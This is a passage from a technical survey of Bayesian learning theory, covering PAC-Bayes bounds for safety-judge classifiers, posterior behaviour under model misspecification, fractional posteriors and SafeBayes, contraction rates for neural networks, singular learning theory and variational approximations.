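The bounds for judges trained on the two larger datasets are close to the measured errors, but the compact models are less accurate than the ones without a useful bound. On Egida, ordinary LoRA had a test error of 0.097, compared with 0.158 for LoRA-GT. Zhu and colleagues' student models kept between 84% and 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

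Optimizing a prompt instead of the model's weights raises the same difficulty. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that there are so many possible prompts that PAC-Bayes bounds with uninformative priors can be vacuous on small datasets, and uses more informative priors instead. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Under a uniform prior, its negative log probability is 576 nats, and with 1,000 examples the bound is the training error plus 0.54. If the prior favours ordinary prose and gives each token a probability of 1/20 on average, the negative log probability falls to about 150 nats and the added term to 0.28.

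A simpler way to get a guarantee is to keep some examples out of training and test on them. Suppose someone trained ordinary LoRA on 634 of the 792 Egida examples and tested it on the other 158. If the error on those were still 0.097, Hoeffding's inequality would put the true error below about 0.19 with 95% confidence, a much tighter bound than 0.360. Dziugaite and Roy report that held-out images give bounds of about 0.03 for their networks. Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data are often scarce, and that a held-out test cannot show which properties of a model make it generalize.

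Both kinds of bound apply only to new data from the same distribution. For the safety judges, Lamb and colleagues count any change to the monitored model, its system prompt or the mix of user prompts as a change of distribution. Zhu and colleagues need labelled examples from a new distribution to bound accuracy on it, and the bound then comes from an ordinary held-out test.

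## What happens when no model in the prior is true?

A PAC-Bayes bound on test error holds even if every model in the prior is false. The contraction theorem of Ghosal and colleagues, however, requires the prior to give probability to models arbitrarily close to the true distribution. If no model comes that close, the models are *misspecified*, the theorem does not apply, and the posterior cannot concentrate around the truth. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives conditions under which the posterior instead concentrates around the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

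### The closest model

The model in the prior with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, P*, also has the lowest expected log loss, because KL divergence measures the extra log loss from predicting with a model instead of the true distribution. For example, if a coin's heads probability is 0.65 but the learner considers only values up to 0.5, P* is the fair coin.

The conclusion is the same as in the theorem from 2000, except that the posterior contracts at rate εₙ around P* instead of P0. The prior mass condition changes little. For some constant L, the prior must give probability at least exp(−Lnεₙ²) to models whose expected log loss is within εₙ² of that of P* and whose average (ln p/p*)² is similarly limited. The coin learner's prior therefore needs enough probability just below 0.5.

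The entropy condition changes more. The original proof used tests that separate P0 from small balls of models. Such tests exist because the average of √(p/p₀) under P0, which is the affinity, is below 1 for every model other than P0. With p* in the denominator, this average can exceed 1. Kleijn and van der Vaart therefore cover the models at a distance between ε and 2ε from P* with convex sets, which contain all mixtures of their members. For every distribution in such a set, some power α between 0 and 1 must satisfy

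P0-average of (p/p*)^α ≤ exp(−ε²/4)

and exp(nεₙ²) sets must be enough, for every ε above εₙ. If a mixture of models has a lower expected log loss than P*, no power satisfies the inequality for that mixture, so no set may contain it. This cannot happen if the model class is itself convex. The ordinary entropy condition is then enough, with a Hellinger distance that weights outcomes by p₀/p*.

The theorem implies that a learner who wrongly assumes normally distributed noise in a regression can still recover the right function. If several models tie for closest, a version of the theorem shows that the posterior concentrates near the tied models as a group. Suppose the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learner allows only means of at least 1 or at most −1. The models with means −1 and 1 then tie for closest. After 10,000 observations, the logarithm of their likelihood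 ratio has a standard deviation of 200, so the learner will almost certainly be convinced of one of them, and chance determines which.

Even when the posterior settles on a unique P*, its width can be wrong. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews results showing that the posterior of a regular misspecified model still approaches a normal distribution, but its credible intervals no longer have the stated coverage. When the Poisson model from two sections ago is fitted to exponential data with mean 10, the posterior standard deviation is about √(10/n), but the sample mean has a standard deviation of 10/√n, about three times as large. A 95% credible interval therefore contains the true mean only about 46% of the time, however large n is.

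### A closest model that classifies badly

P* is closest in terms of log loss, which does not guarantee few classification errors. Suppose the input fully determines the label, and the learner gives equal prior probability to two models:

| Model | Probability given to the right label | Expected log loss | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.51 on every input | 0.67 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 on 80% of inputs, 0.40 on the rest | 0.19 | 0.20 |

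B is P*. After 20 examples its posterior weight is typically above 0.9999, and the posterior odds in its favour keep growing exponentially. The posterior therefore contracts quickly, but to the wrong model for this loss: the learner's test error stays at 0.20, although A classifies every input correctly.

### Classification that never recovers

In that example, the posterior does concentrate on P*. *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) gives a problem in which P* is the best available classifier, but the posterior never concentrates on it.

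The learner has an infinite list of classifiers, each of which outputs the value of its own yes-or-no feature of the input. Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so the learner turns each classifier into a family of models in which the label differs from the classifier's output at an unknown error rate that is the same for all inputs.

One good classifier is wrong on 20% of examples. Grünwald and Langford make all the other classifiers worse by dividing the examples into easy and hard ones. Suppose 40% are easy, and every bad classifier gets those right. On the hard 60%, each bad classifier's output is an independent coin flip, so its overall error is 30%.

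After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, the probability that any given bad classifier has made no errors is 2^(−600). But the list is infinite, so there is probably one with no errors somewhere around the first 2^600 classifiers. Under one of the slowly decreasing priors that Grünwald and Langford allow, that classifier has a prior weight of about 2^(−618). The good classifier has made 200 errors, and even at its best-fitting error rate it gives the observed labels a probability of only about 2^(−722). The bad classifier with no errors gives them a probability of 1, so its posterior probability is more than 2^100 times that of the good one. It soon makes errors on new examples, but by then another classifier further down the list has made none on the larger sample.

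A learner who uses the most probable classifier therefore has a test error of 0.30 at every large sample size, with probability tending to one. When the best error is 0.20, other versions of the construction can raise this error to almost 0.36. For the full posterior-weighted vote, Grünwald and Langford prove that the error can stay at almost 0.259, and they suspect that 0.36 is also possible.

The models are wrong because each assumes that its classifier's errors are independent of the input, when the other features help to reveal them. Low prior probability caused the inconsistency in some of the earlier examples, but here the good classifier can have a prior weight as close to 1 as we like. The KL divergence from the truth to P* can also be arbitrarily small. Grünwald and Langford agree that this exact problem is unlikely to arise in practice, but think related ones may.

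A simple non-Bayesian rule succeeds on the same problem. It applies the previous section's bound for a list of classifiers, with δ = 1/n, and chooses the classifier with the lowest bound on test error. If the good classifier has a prior weight of 0.1, its bound after 1,000 examples is 0.27, compared with 0.47 for the lucky one. As n grows, the rule's test error converges to the lowest in the list, whatever the true distribution.

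A learner that adds all mixtures of models to the prior, which makes the class convex, can still fail, but in a different way, as an example by Grünwald and Langford shows. Three yes-or-no features predict a label. On half the examples all three equal the label, and on the other half only one does, chosen at random. A model that relies on one feature has a test error of 1/3 and, at best, an expected log loss of 0.64. The closest mixture averages the three features' predictions equally, which gives the right label a probability of 1 in the first case and 1/3 in the second, for a lower expected log loss of 0.55. But it picks the wrong label whenever the features disagree, so its test error is 1/2.

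### Regression with the wrong noise

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) found in simulations that a mixture can also beat every single model in log loss in ordinary linear regression. Their learner predicts a number from up to 50 input variables, averaging over models that use the first k variables, for k from 0 to 50, with standard priors. The true function is 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables.

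In the misspecified version, a fair coin flip for each example decides whether its inputs and outcome are all exactly zero. If they are not, the inputs are random and the noise has variance 0.05. The models assume one noise variance for all examples, and P* has the correct function with the average variance, 0.025. The data contain no outliers, and the all-zero examples lie exactly on the correct function.

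Over 30 runs, the Bayesian learner did very well when the noise was constant and "dismally" when it was not. It put its posterior weight on models with many irrelevant variables, had a high squared error and was overconfident about its accuracy. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed even larger ones when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 variables. With constant noise, the extra variables made almost no difference. The results suggest that the learner would never recover with infinitely many variables, but Grünwald and van Ommen have not proved this.

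This is consistent with the limit on total log loss in the previous section, which also limits how far the learner's total can exceed that of P*, even though P* is false. The learner has to do about as well as P* in log loss, but it can do so without using models near P*.

In these simulations, the learner averages many functions that each follow the noise closely. The functions agree when the inputs are zero and disagree elsewhere, so the averaged forecast is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. This forecast resembles the real data more than any single model does. In one run, the learner's total log loss stayed below that of P* until about 100 observations. At around 90 observations, a lead as large as the learner's would have had probability below e^(−30) if the prior and models had been right.

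For a single model, a low log loss goes with a low squared error, but a mixture can have one without the other. P* has an expected squared error of 0.025 and an expected log loss of −0.43 (log loss can be negative because densities can exceed 1). Suppose a normal forecast has variance 0.0025 at zero and 0.1 elsewhere, and its mean is far enough off to double the expected squared error to 0.05. Its expected log loss is −0.90, much better than that of P*. If only log loss matters, the Bayesian learner has not failed here.

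### Raising the likelihood to a power

One remedy is the *fractional posterior*, which raises the likelihood to a power α below one. For a coin, each flip then counts as α flips, so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a + αk, b + α(n − k)) after k heads in n flips.

The infinite list of classifiers shows why this helps. If we divide the likelihood of a bad classifier that assumes it never errs by that of the good classifier at an error rate of 0.20, the ratio averages 1.4 for one example and 1.4ⁿ for n examples. This growth comes from the rare cases where a bad classifier makes no errors on the data, and an infinite list contains plenty of such classifiers. If we raise the ratio to the power 1/3, its average is at most 0.994 per example, whatever error rate the bad classifier assumes. Because the prior weights sum to at most one, the average of the weighted total over all the bad classifiers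 also shrinks exponentially, even though there are infinitely many.

Grünwald and van Ommen give the general version of this argument. If α is small enough that the average of (p/p*)^α is at most 1 for every model, the fractional posterior is identical to an ordinary posterior over a modified set of models that contains the truth, so the usual convergence theorems apply.

If the original models are well specified, any power below one meets this requirement. *Bayesian fractional posteriors* (2016) shows that the prior mass condition is then enough for contraction, without an entropy condition. The fractional posterior can contract in some problems where the ordinary posterior is inconsistent. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) describes a similar result for misspecified models, also without an entropy condition, although all its examples have convex parameter spaces.

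Fractional posteriors contract more slowly than ordinary ones. When both contract, the rate in *Bayesian fractional posteriors* is worse by a factor of 1/(1 − α). That factor grows without bound as α approaches one, but *Semiparametric inference using fractional posteriors* (2023) obtains a sharper rate for priors that also satisfy an entropy condition. The effective sample size is then αn, so with α = 0.1 a thousand observations carry as much information as a hundred would in an ordinary posterior.

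A lower power also widens credible intervals. In the Poisson example, α = 0.1 gives exactly the right width. Jewson notes that with several parameters, one power generally cannot correct all the intervals at once. Jewson also cites a 2025 result by Agnoletto and colleagues that a power arises naturally in linear regression when the learner specifies only the mean and variance of the outcome instead of its full distribution.

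The best power depends on the unknown truth. For each candidate power, Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm predicts each observation with a single model drawn at random from the fractional posterior given the earlier observations. It then picks the power with the lowest total expected log loss. Picking the power whose predictive distribution has the lowest log loss does not work, because that criterion favors the same mixtures that caused the problem and tends to select a power near one. In the regression experiments, SafeBayes was slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the noise was constant. When the noise varied, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as it did with constant noise to reach the same error, as expected when half of the observations carry little information.

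In 2014, Grünwald and van Ommen posted a longer version of the study, which also describes a convergence theorem for SafeBayes. The theorem requires a fixed limit on the ratio between any two models' densities, which regression models with normal noise do not satisfy. It applies to the average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far, not to the latest posterior.

### Brittleness

Even when a learner's models are only very slightly wrong, its conclusions can be far off. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) summarizes theorems in which arbitrarily small changes to the prior and the model class can move a posterior conclusion as far as its range allows.

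Suppose, for example, that a learner models temperatures as normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and one recorded reading is 0.31742. We change every model with a mean below 100 so that it gives probability zero to an interval of width 0.00001 around that reading, and we spread the lost probability over other values. No model changes by more than 0.000004 in total variation. But the altered models give the data probability zero, so the posterior moves entirely to means of 100 or more. Model A failed for the same reason in an earlier section, where it gave the number 20 probability zero.

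According to Owhadi and colleagues, Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, because each outcome has some fixed probability that a small enough change cannot remove. Problems arise with continuous quantities, including finely rounded ones, when the learner has only finite information about the true distribution. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) studies learners who specify a prior only through a large but finite number of moments, such as the mean and variance of the data. Many priors match the specified moments, and they can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

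How much this matters in practice is debatable. The change in the temperature example depends on knowing the reading in advance. If somebody chose the interval before seeing the data, the chance of at least one of 1,000 readings falling inside it would be at most 0.4%. The result also depends on measuring small changes in total variation, because a model can rule out an outcome and still change very little by that measure. If instead every density is allowed to change by at most 0.001% of its value at each point, the odds between two models change by at most about 2% after 1,000 observations. A learner who can justify that stricter kind of closeness avoids this particular failure, but knowing a few moments of the distribution does not justify it.

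## What has been proved for neural networks?

One way to avoid misspecification is to use models that can approximate any continuous function, such as neural networks. A network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. With d inputs and one hidden layer of k units, its output is

f(x) = sum over m = 1, …, k of aₘ × max(0, uₘ·x + bₘ)

Here uₘ·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, and max(0, t), the ReLU function, replaces negative values with zero. We call the numbers aₘ, uₘ and bₘ the network's *weights*. A deep network has several hidden layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as inputs. Any prior over the weights gives a prior over functions, and several theorems show that the resulting posteriors contract around the true function.

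### Functions, not weights

These theorems concern the function that a network computes, because data cannot determine its weights. Renumbering the hidden units changes the weights but not the function, and ten units can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways. Doubling uₘ and bₘ while halving aₘ also leaves the function unchanged, as does any change to uₘ and bₘ when aₘ is zero. Settings that compute the same function give the data the same probability. If renumbering the units does not change the prior density, it does not change the posterior density either, however much data arrives. The posterior can therefore concentrate on one function but not on one setting of the weights.

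The prior mass condition is usually the hardest to check. Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors on the weights*, describe the usual method, which is to find a network that approximates the true function and then show that the prior gives enough probability to weights near that network's weights. The choice of prior is therefore limited by which approximating networks mathematicians know how to construct.

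### Networks that grow with the data

Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, approximated the true function with sparse networks, in which most weights are exactly zero. Their prior makes each weight either zero or uniform between −1 and 1, and gives equal probability to all patterns with the same number of nonzero weights. If the true function is α-smooth in d inputs, with α below d, the posterior contracts at the rate n^(−α/(2α + d)), up to a logarithmic factor. No method can do much better over the whole class of such functions. The network's width and number of nonzero weights also have priors, so the learner doesn't need to know α.

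The theorem measures error only at the training inputs, and it requires very large networks. With ten input variables, Polson and Ročková's depth formula gives 78 hidden layers at 1,000 examples and 128 at a million. For α = 1, the approximation result they use also requires at least 122,880 units in each layer.

In practice, most people use dense networks with independent normal priors on the weights. Earlier approximations by dense networks did not suit these priors, because greater accuracy required ever larger weights and normal priors give large weights very little density. The standard normal density at 100, for example, is e^(−5000) times its value at zero. Kong and Kim proved that dense networks can approximate smooth functions just as well with all weights below a fixed bound. The prior then only needs reasonable density at moderate weights, which normal priors and many others have.

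The number of weights explains the rate. Kong and Kim's networks have width proportional to n^(d/(4α + 2d)), so the number of weights grows like n^(d/(2α + d)), ignoring logarithms. If each weight has to fall in a narrow interval, the prior probability that they all do is roughly exp(−n^(d/(2α + d))). For εₙ = n^(−α/(2α + d)), this is exp(−nεₙ²), the amount the prior mass condition requires.

Kong and Kim measure error over new inputs, after clipping the network's outputs at a known bound on the true function. Their theorems cover regression and two-class classification. In classification, the class probabilities converge at the rate above, so the excess classification error shrinks at least as fast.

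Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, also use dense networks, but their priors make large weights much more likely. A Cauchy density at 100 is still about one ten-thousandth of its value at zero. Their posterior adapts to unknown smoothness without a prior on the network's size, though most of their results concern a fractional posterior. *Leveraging tails for adaptation* (2026) explains how to extend this kind of result from regression to density estimation. We get a density by exponentiating a network's output and rescaling it to integrate to one. The fractional posterior then contracts in total variation.

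In *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025) return to sparse networks and the ordinary posterior. They allow functions with jumps and functions that are smoother in some inputs than in others.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the priors of Polson and Ročková, Kong and Kim, and Castillo and Egels all depend on the sample size n, through the network's depth, its width or the scale of its weights. A learner who chooses a prior for 1,000 examples and then receives a million more can keep updating it, but the contraction theorems for the larger sample apply only to a learner who started with the prior for 1,001,000. The merging theorem and the limit on total log loss don't apply to priors that change with n either, because both require a single distribution over the whole infinite sequence of observations.

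### One prior for every sample size

Nguyen and colleagues removed this dependence for dense networks with one hidden layer. Their prior first draws the number of units k, for example with probability 2^(−k), and then draws the weights. Wide networks may need large output weights aₘ, which the prior can allow for by drawing them from a uniform distribution over a range that grows with k, a normal distribution with variance k^(3/d), or a Cauchy distribution that doesn't depend on k. None of these choices involves n, the smoothness of the true function or a bound on its size.

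The theorem concerns regression with normal noise of variance 1 and a fractional posterior with power η. It measures the distance between a function f and the true function f₀ by a Rényi divergence:

D = −ln(average over inputs of exp(−η(1 − η)(f − f₀)²/2)) / (1 − η)

If f is off by c at every input, D is ηc²/2. The main step is an inequality, their Lemma 1. Suppose the prior gives a probability of at least exp(−c₀nε²) to functions within ε of f₀ at every input. Then for any J above (c₀ + η)/(1 − η), the posterior probability of functions with D greater than Jε², averaged over data sets, is at most

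exp(−nε²/8) + exp(−((1 − η)J − c₀ − η)nε²)

Nguyen and colleagues state this for a shrinking sequence of radii, but their proof works at each n separately. With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.063, nε² is 40. If η = 0.5, c₀ = 1, J = 4 and the prior gives a probability of at least e^(−40) to functions within 0.063 of the truth, the posterior gives an average probability of at most 0.007 to functions with D above 0.016. A function off by 0.25 everywhere has a D of 0.016.

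The proof has the same outline as that of Ghosal and colleagues but is shorter. It bounds the denominator of the posterior from below using the average log-likelihood ratio of functions near f₀. With normal noise and fixed inputs, this average is normal, so it is exponentially unlikely to be very low. Bounding the numerator requires no tests or entropy condition. The η-th power of the likelihood ratio between f and f₀ has an average under the truth of exactly exp(−(1 − η)nD), so functions far from f₀ have little total weight, however many of them there are. For the ordinary posterior, η is 1 and the average is 1 for every function, so the argument gives no bound.

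What remains is to bound the prior mass near f₀. For α up to 1, a network with k units can approximate any α-smooth function to within a constant times k^(−α/d), so accuracy ε takes about ε^(−d/α) units. The prior has to produce a network of that width with every weight in a narrow interval. The negative logarithm of this probability grows like ε^(−d/α) × ln(1/ε). Setting that equal to nε² gives a squared error of order

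(ln n / n)^(2α/(2α + d))

The best possible rate is the same without the logarithm, provided that the density of the inputs lies between two positive constants.

Lemma 1 is explicit, but the final theorem holds "for all sufficiently large n", with constants that Nguyen and colleagues don't calculate. We can roughly estimate the sample sizes by assuming that the constant in the approximation is 1. For α = 1 and an accuracy of 0.1, ten units are then enough for one input, but ten inputs require ten billion units. With ten inputs, balancing the prior mass against nε² takes about two trillion examples.

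### Clipping and simulations

A small Rényi divergence, like a small Hellinger distance, doesn't guarantee a small squared error, so Nguyen and colleagues clip the functions they draw from the posterior. If the clipped function and f₀ both lie between −1 and 1 and η is 0.5, the squared error is at most about 5.1 × D, which gives 0.08 in the case with 10,000 examples.

To set the clipping level from the data, they divide the input space into cells, with ln n intervals (rounded up) along each side, and average the labels in each cell. The clipping level is the largest absolute average plus 2. The proof requires enough examples in every cell to make its average reliable, but with ten input variables there are more cells than examples until n reaches about 4 × 10^15. A second rule uses at most n^(1/4) cells and ignores those with few examples. It gives the same rate for any distribution of inputs,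 but a weaker bound on the posterior probability of large errors.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran simulations with one input. For the function |sin(2πx)|, with normal weights and η = 0.9, the average squared errors over 50 data sets were:

| Examples | Squared error |
| --- | --- |
| 64 | 0.123 |
| 256 | 0.091 |
| 1,024 | 0.011 |
| 4,096 | 0.004 |

According to the rate, the error should fall by slightly more than half at each step. Instead it fell by 26%, then 88%, then 64%. The best constant forecast for this function has a squared error of 0.095, so with 256 examples the learner had learned almost nothing about the function's shape, which the rate did not predict even in one dimension.

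Besides the need for clipping, Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithm in the rate is necessary. They suggest that their approach could extend to deep networks and to functions smoother than α = 1, but have not proved it. The ordinary posterior would need some further way to control very large networks that fit the data by chance. The theorem also doesn't show that credible intervals contain the true value. In the fits that Nguyen and colleagues plot, the 95% intervals all miss it at the sharp minimum in the middle.

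*Posterior Concentration of Bayesian Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Elliptic PDEs* (Zhao and Lu, 2026) proves a near-optimal rate for a different problem, estimating the solution of a differential equation from noisy measurements of its source term and boundary values. The result is for the ordinary posterior, and the prior also doesn't refer to n. The networks are sparse, and their width, the number of nonzero weights and the size of the weights are all random. Their depth is fixed, but it depends on an upper limit for the smoothness of the solution.

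### The arithmetic of dimension

All these rates get worse as the number of inputs d grows. Ignoring logarithms, the squared error shrinks like n^(−2α/(2α + d)), so halving it multiplies the data needed by

2^(1 + d/(2α))

| Inputs | Data needed to halve the squared error, α = 1 | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.8 times as much | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 11 times |
| 100 | 2 × 10^15 times | 7 × 10^7 times |
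| 784 | about 10^118 times | about 10^59 times |

The images of handwritten digits that Dziugaite and Roy used have 784 pixels each. For the factor to fall to four with such images, α would have to be 392.

Better algorithms cannot change this, because the rate is a lower bound for every method. Nguyen and colleagues prove the bound by dividing the input space into small cells and placing a bump in some of them. The bumps are so small that the few examples in a cell can't reliably show whether it has one. Cutting each side of a 784-dimensional cube in half already gives about 10^236 cells, so almost all contain no examples.

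Yet Dziugaite and Roy's networks had a test error of about 3% after training on 55,000 images. The lower bound is for the worst function in the class, with inputs spread over the whole cube, and digit recognition is evidently much easier. A theorem that explains why networks succeed on images needs a more specific assumption than smoothness.

### Structure that nobody can verify

One such assumption is that the true function is a composition of simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. For example, a function of eight inputs might combine them in groups of two or three and then combine the results. Castillo and Egels, and Kong and Kim, prove that for such functions the hardest component determines the rate. If that component has t inputs and smoothness α, t replaces d in the rate. Suppose a function of 784 pixels is a composition of functions with two inputs each, all with α = 1. Halving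 the squared error then takes four times as much data, instead of 10^118 times as much.

A rough later component can spoil this. If a later component has smoothness below 1, the effective smoothness of each earlier component is its own smoothness multiplied by that of the later one. In the example, if the last component has smoothness 1/2, the factor rises from four to eight.

Lee and colleagues also consider functions that are rough in some inputs and smooth in others. They define an *intrinsic dimension* by dividing the lowest smoothness by the smoothness in each input and adding the results. A function with smoothness 1 in one input and 4 in nine others has intrinsic dimension 1 + 9/4 = 3.25. Halving the squared error then takes about six times as much data, instead of the 64 times it would take if the smoothness were 1 in all ten inputs.

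The inputs may also occupy only a small part of the space, and Castillo and Egels show that the rate then depends on the dimension of that part. Goyal and Póczos assumed 19 dimensions for images like those in ImageNet. With that dimension and α = 1, halving the squared error would take about 1,450 times as much data, which is far less than 10^118 times as much but still discouraging.

Nobody can verify such structure for images or text. Kong and Kim motivate it by noting that images have features at several levels, from edges and textures to objects and scenes. This makes composition plausible, but it doesn't establish how many inputs each component has or how smooth it is. Any finite set of labelled images fits both a simple composition and a function that differs from it between those images. Researchers can estimate the dimension of a set of images, but the smoothness of the true function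 depends on its values at images nobody has labelled. Text consists of discrete symbols, so smoothness has no clear meaning until somebody decides how to represent them as numbers. The structural theorems therefore may explain why networks learn well, but they don't guarantee that a given network will.

### A fixed network

Engineers usually choose a network without a rule that ties its width to the sample size. In *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Coulson and Wells (2026) criticize much of the existing theory as unrealistic and prove results for any fixed, finite network.

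Coulson and Wells study a learner who observes p numbers, each equal to an unknown mean plus normal noise of variance 1, and estimates the p means. Using the observations themselves as estimates gives a total expected squared error of p, whatever the means are, and no method has a lower worst-case error. Their prior for the means is the distribution of the outputs of a ReLU network with normal weights of fixed variance. When p is at least 3, the posterior mean under this prior has an expected error above p for some true means, because the prior gives too little probability to large values and the learner shrinks them too much. When p is at least 5, a suitable further prior on the scale of the outputs ensures that the expected error never exceeds p. These results hold without taking a limit, but they concern a much simpler task than learning a function.

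The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory* for a fixed model and a growing number of examples. Networks are *singular models*, because many settings of their weights give the same function and the posterior over the weights doesn't approach a normal curve. Watanabe showed that the posterior predictive distribution nevertheless has a simple expected excess log loss. If the model contains the truth, the excess is close to

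λ/n

for large n. The *learning coefficient* λ measures how quickly the prior mass near the truth shrinks. Apart from logarithmic factors, the prior probability of models whose KL divergence from the truth is at most e is proportional to e^λ. In a regular model with d parameters this probability shrinks like e^(d/2), so λ is d/2. The total excess after n examples is then about (d/2) × ln n, as in the formula of Clarke and Barron, and each further example adds about d/(2n). In a singular model λ is usually smaller.

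### A singular model with two weights

The model y = abx + noise is a network with one input and one hidden unit, without the ReLU. The noise is normal with variance 1, and the average of x² is 1. If the true slope is zero, the KL divergence from the truth to the model is (ab)²/2, which is zero whenever a or b is zero. The values of (a, b) that match the truth therefore form two crossing lines instead of a single point.

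Give a and b independent uniform priors between −1 and 1. The prior probability that the slope ab is within t of zero is

t × (1 + ln(1/t))

For t = 0.01 this is 0.056. In a regular model with two separate slopes, y = ax + bz + noise, where z is independent of x and on the same scale, the probability that (a, b) lies within 0.01 of zero is only 0.00008. Since t = √(2e), the probability in the first model shrinks like √e, apart from the logarithm, so λ is 1/2. In the regular model it shrinks like e, so λ is 1. The first model therefore has about half the excess log loss of the second, although both have two parameters.

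### Why λ/n is still a limit

The formula λ/n leaves out terms that may be large at a given n, so it is not a finite-sample bound. For the model y = abx, the logarithm in the prior probability adds a term of about −1/(n ln n), which lowers the excess by roughly 29% at 1,000 examples and 14% at a million.

In other models the formula can be wrong by much more. Suppose one hidden unit has 100 independent inputs:

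y = a(b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀₀x₁₀₀) + noise

If all the true slopes are zero, λ is again 1/2. If any is nonzero, λ is 50, because 100 slopes then have to be estimated from the data. If the slopes are nonzero but tiny, with squares that add up to 0.0001, λ/n is 0.05 at 1,000 examples, but forecasting as if all the slopes were zero has an excess log loss of only 0.00005. For a learner with a standard normal prior on a and normal priors with variance 0.01 on the b's, the actual excess is about 0.0006. The learner can't yet distinguish the slopes from zero, and λ/n becomes a good approximation only after several million examples.

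In this example λ/n was too pessimistic. The general difficulty is that the coefficient λ depends on the unknown truth, and an arbitrarily small change in the truth can change it from 1/2 to 50. The theory also keeps the network fixed while n tends to infinity, whereas many real networks have more weights than training examples.

### Estimates for real networks

Mathematicians have calculated λ exactly for some simple networks, but for most others it has to be estimated. In 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed a method for large networks. It starts from the trained weights and samples nearby weights from a fractional posterior with power 1/ln n. The estimate of λ is the average rise in training loss, multiplied by n/ln n. In a regular model with d parameters the average rise is about d × ln n/(2n), so the method gives d/2, which is the correct value. The estimate is lower when the weights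 can change in many directions without raising the loss.

Zach Furman and Lau tested the method in 2024 on networks without ReLU, for which theory gives λ. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights, and they stayed the same when the weights were rescaled without changing the function. In the same year, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to a small language model with about three million weights. Their estimates mostly rose during training and ended in the tens, far below half the number of weights, which is about 1.5 million.

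These figures suggest that trained networks are far simpler than their size implies, but they don't bound test error. The method samples only near one trained network, while λ in Watanabe's formula belongs to the posterior over all weights. The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings, and the sampler may miss some important directions. Even an exact λ would give the excess log loss only if the network can represent the true distribution and there are enough examples for the asymptotic formula to apply. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for a language model.

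## How do the posteriors used in deep learning differ from those in the theorems?

The contraction theorems for neural networks describe the exact posterior, which nobody can calculate for a network of useful size. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 270,000 weights, so even a grid with two values per weight would have 2^270,000 points. People who want a Bayesian neural network approximate the posterior and often also sharpen it. Most people train a single set of weights and never use a posterior.

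### Variational posteriors

*Variational inference* replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, the distribution Q with the smallest KL(Q‖posterior). In the usual family, called *mean-field*, each weight has its own distribution, independent of the others. If these distributions are normal, each weight is described by a mean and a variance.

Zhang and Gao (2017), in *Convergence Rates of Variational Posterior Distributions*, prove that contraction can survive this replacement. Their conditions are those of Ghosal and colleagues with slightly stricter versions of the tests and the prior mass condition. For independent data, the average squared distance between the variational posterior's models and P0 is then at most a constant times

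εₙ² + γₙ²

The first term is the squared rate of the exact posterior. The second accounts for the approximation, and nγₙ² is the smallest KL(Q‖posterior), averaged over data sets, that any Q in the family achieves.

For mean-field families, Zhang and Gao give a condition under which the second term does not slow the rate. Suppose the weights are independent under the prior, and some box, made of one interval per weight, contains only models close to P0 and has prior probability at least exp(−Cnεₙ²). The prior restricted to that box, Q, is mean-field, and KL(Q‖prior) is minus the logarithm of the box's prior probability, which is at most Cnεₙ². This keeps γₙ² within a constant multiple of εₙ².

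The network proofs in the previous section already bound the prior mass by requiring every weight to fall in a narrow interval, and together these intervals form such a box. Castillo and Egels obtain near-optimal rates for a mean-field version of their fractional posterior. *Efficient Variational Inference for Sparse Deep Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2020) proves contraction for sparse networks, with an approximation error that differs from the estimation error only by a logarithmic factor. For Gaussian processes, *Adaptive sparse variational approximations for Gaussian process regression* (2025) shows that the variational posterior keeps the exact posterior's rate if the variational family comes close enough to the exact posterior for at least one good setting of the prior.

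However, a rate leaves out constant factors, and mean-field approximations can get those badly wrong. An example is the regression y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise, with noise and prior variances of 1, where the two inputs are always equal, both 1 or both −1. After 100 examples, the data determine a + b precisely but give no information about a − b. The exact posterior therefore has a strong negative correlation between a and b, which a mean-field distribution cannot have.

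| | Variance of the prediction at (1, 1) | Variance of the prediction at (1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact posterior | 0.010 | 2 |
| Mean-field | 0.020 | 0.020 |

At (1, 1), the kind of input that training produces, the mean-field variance is about twice the correct one, however much data arrives. Yet γₙ² is only about 0.02 at 100 examples and tends to zero. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove that in any linear regression with a spherical normal prior, the mean-field predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never below the exact one. People usually warn of the opposite error, overconfidence, which appears here at (1, −1).

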